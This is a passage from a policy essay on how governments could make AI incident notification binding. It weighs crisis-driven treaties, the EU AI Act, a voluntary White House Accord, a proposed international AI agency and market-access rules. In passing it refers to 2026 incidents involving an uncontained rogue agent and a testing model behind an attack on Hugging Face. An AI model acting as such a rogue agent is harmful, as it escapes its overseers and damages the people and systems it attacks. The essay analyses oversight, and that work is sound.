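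- **COVID-19.** The pandemic killed more than seven million people by the official count. Governments disputed where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and often distrusted the experts. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that it left little or no lasting international machinery for similar threats.

They infer that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls about equally on all the major powers, experts in the affected field already have recognised authority, and bodies that can coordinate a response already exist. A fault that froze payments in New York, Shanghai and Frankfurt on the same morning would fit these conditions well. If a Chinese model damaged the American power grid, the two governments would be more likely to blame each other than to negotiate.

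The argument is plausible, but three cases can't support much of it. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and three cases cover at most three of them, too few to tell which conditions matter. The researchers also chose the cases for their different responses, already knowing the outcomes. COVID-19 arguably met two of the conditions, since it struck every major power and the WHO already existed. It also led to the 2024 amendments and a Pandemic Agreement, although important parts of the agreement are not binding. WannaCry is partly credited with establishing that hospitals are off limits to state hackers, but a group of UN experts had written the relevant norms by 2015, two years before the attack.

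Nuclear accidents allow a slightly fairer comparison, because the field and the international agency stay the same. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to no treaty. Chernobyl led to two within five months. Fukushima in 2011, which had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, led only to a non-binding action plan. Chernobyl harmed other countries and also exposed a gap in the law, since no general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. AI has the same gap today, which is mildly encouraging for adoption, although the comparison again rests on three cases whose outcomes were already known.

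The AI incidents of 2026 were a minor test of the theory. So far they have led only to a voluntary accord and a channel between two governments, perhaps because they were too small. A much larger incident might frighten governments into cooperating, or into acting alone, as the American government did when it restricted Claude Fable 5 for users worldwide.

Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to draft treaties now, with the main obligations and wording fixed and separate modules that negotiators can adapt to the crisis. The treaties should rely on existing enforcement bodies wherever possible. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before other governments agreed, which saved time. This example supports drafting early but gives little support for waiting for a crisis,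 since no sudden disaster preceded the amendment.

A notification rule is easy to draft, and the main risk is that governments will approve a text that commits them to nothing. They would learn more by testing the draft in a scenario exercise, a method Chatham House recommends. Officials from ten countries could spend a day responding to an invented incident, using the draft text and real telephone numbers, to find out which clauses fail.

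### Existing law, voluntary commitments or a new agency

Henna Virkkunen's claim that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI is worth taking seriously. The Act already applies to American and Chinese developers that sell their models in the EU, and it provides for large fines and an office to receive reports. A second regime might make engineers report the same incident twice while a rogue agent is still uncontained.

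But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market. It less clearly covers a model still in testing, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and it doesn't require the Commission to warn other countries. The EU could close both gaps by amending the Act, so Virkkunen may be right that it already has most of the law it needs.

The White House Accord of September 2026 reflects another position, that voluntary commitments are enough. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It came within weeks of that summer's disclosures, while a law might have taken years. Its signatories include most of the companies that a treaty would need to reach. Companies also sometimes do more than the law requires, as when Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in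 that outsiders might never have discovered.

However, CNA notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. No Chinese company signed it, and no foreign government is a party. A company can keep all its promises about auditors and committees and still take 30 days to tell Australia about a breach. Voluntary commitments work best when companies have little to lose by keeping them, which is not true of reporting an embarrassing incident.

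The 400 scientists who signed October's open letter want an international body. Belfield had described a more ambitious one two years earlier. His International AI Agency would grow out of the network of national safety institutes, first testing frontier models and eventually inspecting data centres. Under his proposal, states without an approved regulatory system could not import advanced chips. He thinks international oversight could focus on five to ten companies, because frontier training needs so much expensive hardware.

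Access to chips is a clever incentive, but it works least well on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States would control much of the supply, and China is already developing its own chips because of American export controls. Belfield also acknowledges that building such institutions may take years or decades, and that his case weakens if companies find ways to train frontier models with less computing power. Inspecting data centres probably requires a new agency, but an existing organisation could host a notification desk much sooner, because the desk needs only a few dozen people and a telephone that someone always answers.

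### Five routes to adoption

| Route | How a state becomes bound | Precedent | Would it bind the main frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | It ratifies the treaty | Nuclear notification convention | Only if the US and China ratify it and pass national laws |
| Rules with an opt-out | It doesn't object in time | International Health Regulations | Only if the US and China stay in and pass national laws |
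| Small group of willing states | It joins | Intelligence-sharing alliances | Few of them, unless the US joins |
| Protocol within an existing body | National regulators adopt it | Basel III | Only where a national regulator has power over them |
| Condition of market access | No foreign state has to agree | Drug safety reporting | Yes, if they want to sell in that market |

A new treaty would have the most authority, but it can take a long time. The Pandemic Agreement took more than three years to negotiate, and the United States isn't part of it. An American president normally needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. An AI treaty might move much faster after a disaster, as the nuclear convention did, and that is the best reason to have a draft ready.

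An opt-out rule binds every government that doesn't object, so it is an effective way to bring in those with no strong opinion. A WHO member, for example, currently has ten months to reject an amendment to the health regulations and is bound by it if it does nothing. WHO reports that only four states rejected an earlier set of amendments, adopted in 2022. The procedure does little about a government that is opposed, as the American rejection in 2025 showed. An AI version would also need a founding treaty like the WHO's constitution, which gives the members' assembly the power to make such rules.

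A small group of countries could start within months. Chatham House suggests that allied countries form rapid-response teams from their AI safety institutes, because they already trust each other and share intelligence. Without the United States, the group would have direct power over few developers, although British law could reach some of Google's work because Google DeepMind is based in London. The group could still exchange victims' reports and practise responding to emergency calls. If it excluded poorer countries, it would repeat a mistake of the financial reforms after 2008, in which states that had suffered from the crisis had little say.

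Basel III is an encouraging precedent for a protocol within an existing body, because most major financial centres, including the United States and China, follow it even though it isn't a treaty. National regulators turn the common standard into rules that banks have to obey. For AI, the EU has such a regulator, and California, New York and Illinois have something close to one, but the American federal government doesn't. A protocol would therefore bind companies only where legislators had already given a regulator the power to turn it into rules.

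A government can bind a foreign company without its home government's agreement only by setting conditions on market access. Drug regulation is a good model. A company that sells a medicine in the United States must report serious, unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, even if the patient lives abroad. The EU could similarly require any developer that sells in its market to report listed incidents anywhere in the world, including those involving unreleased models. It could then warn the countries at risk.

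A developer can respond by leaving the market. In 2024, Meta withheld an advanced version of its Llama model from the EU because of uncertainty about the rules. Sending a short report would cost far less than giving up European customers, so a withdrawal over this rule alone seems unlikely. US retaliation is a bigger danger. In 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The EU would be in a stronger position if Japan, Brazil, Australia and others adopted the same rule and reporting form, and if the rule applied equally to Chinese and European developers.

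This route would also miss developers that sell only at home, or that give their weights away and have no business in the participating countries, because they have little to lose by ignoring the rule. A market-access rule could still cover most of the companies behind the incidents of 2026, and it could begin before the United States and China agree on anything. Participating governments could send the resulting warnings through a desk in an existing international body, which would give them some experience if a crisis later made a treaty possible.
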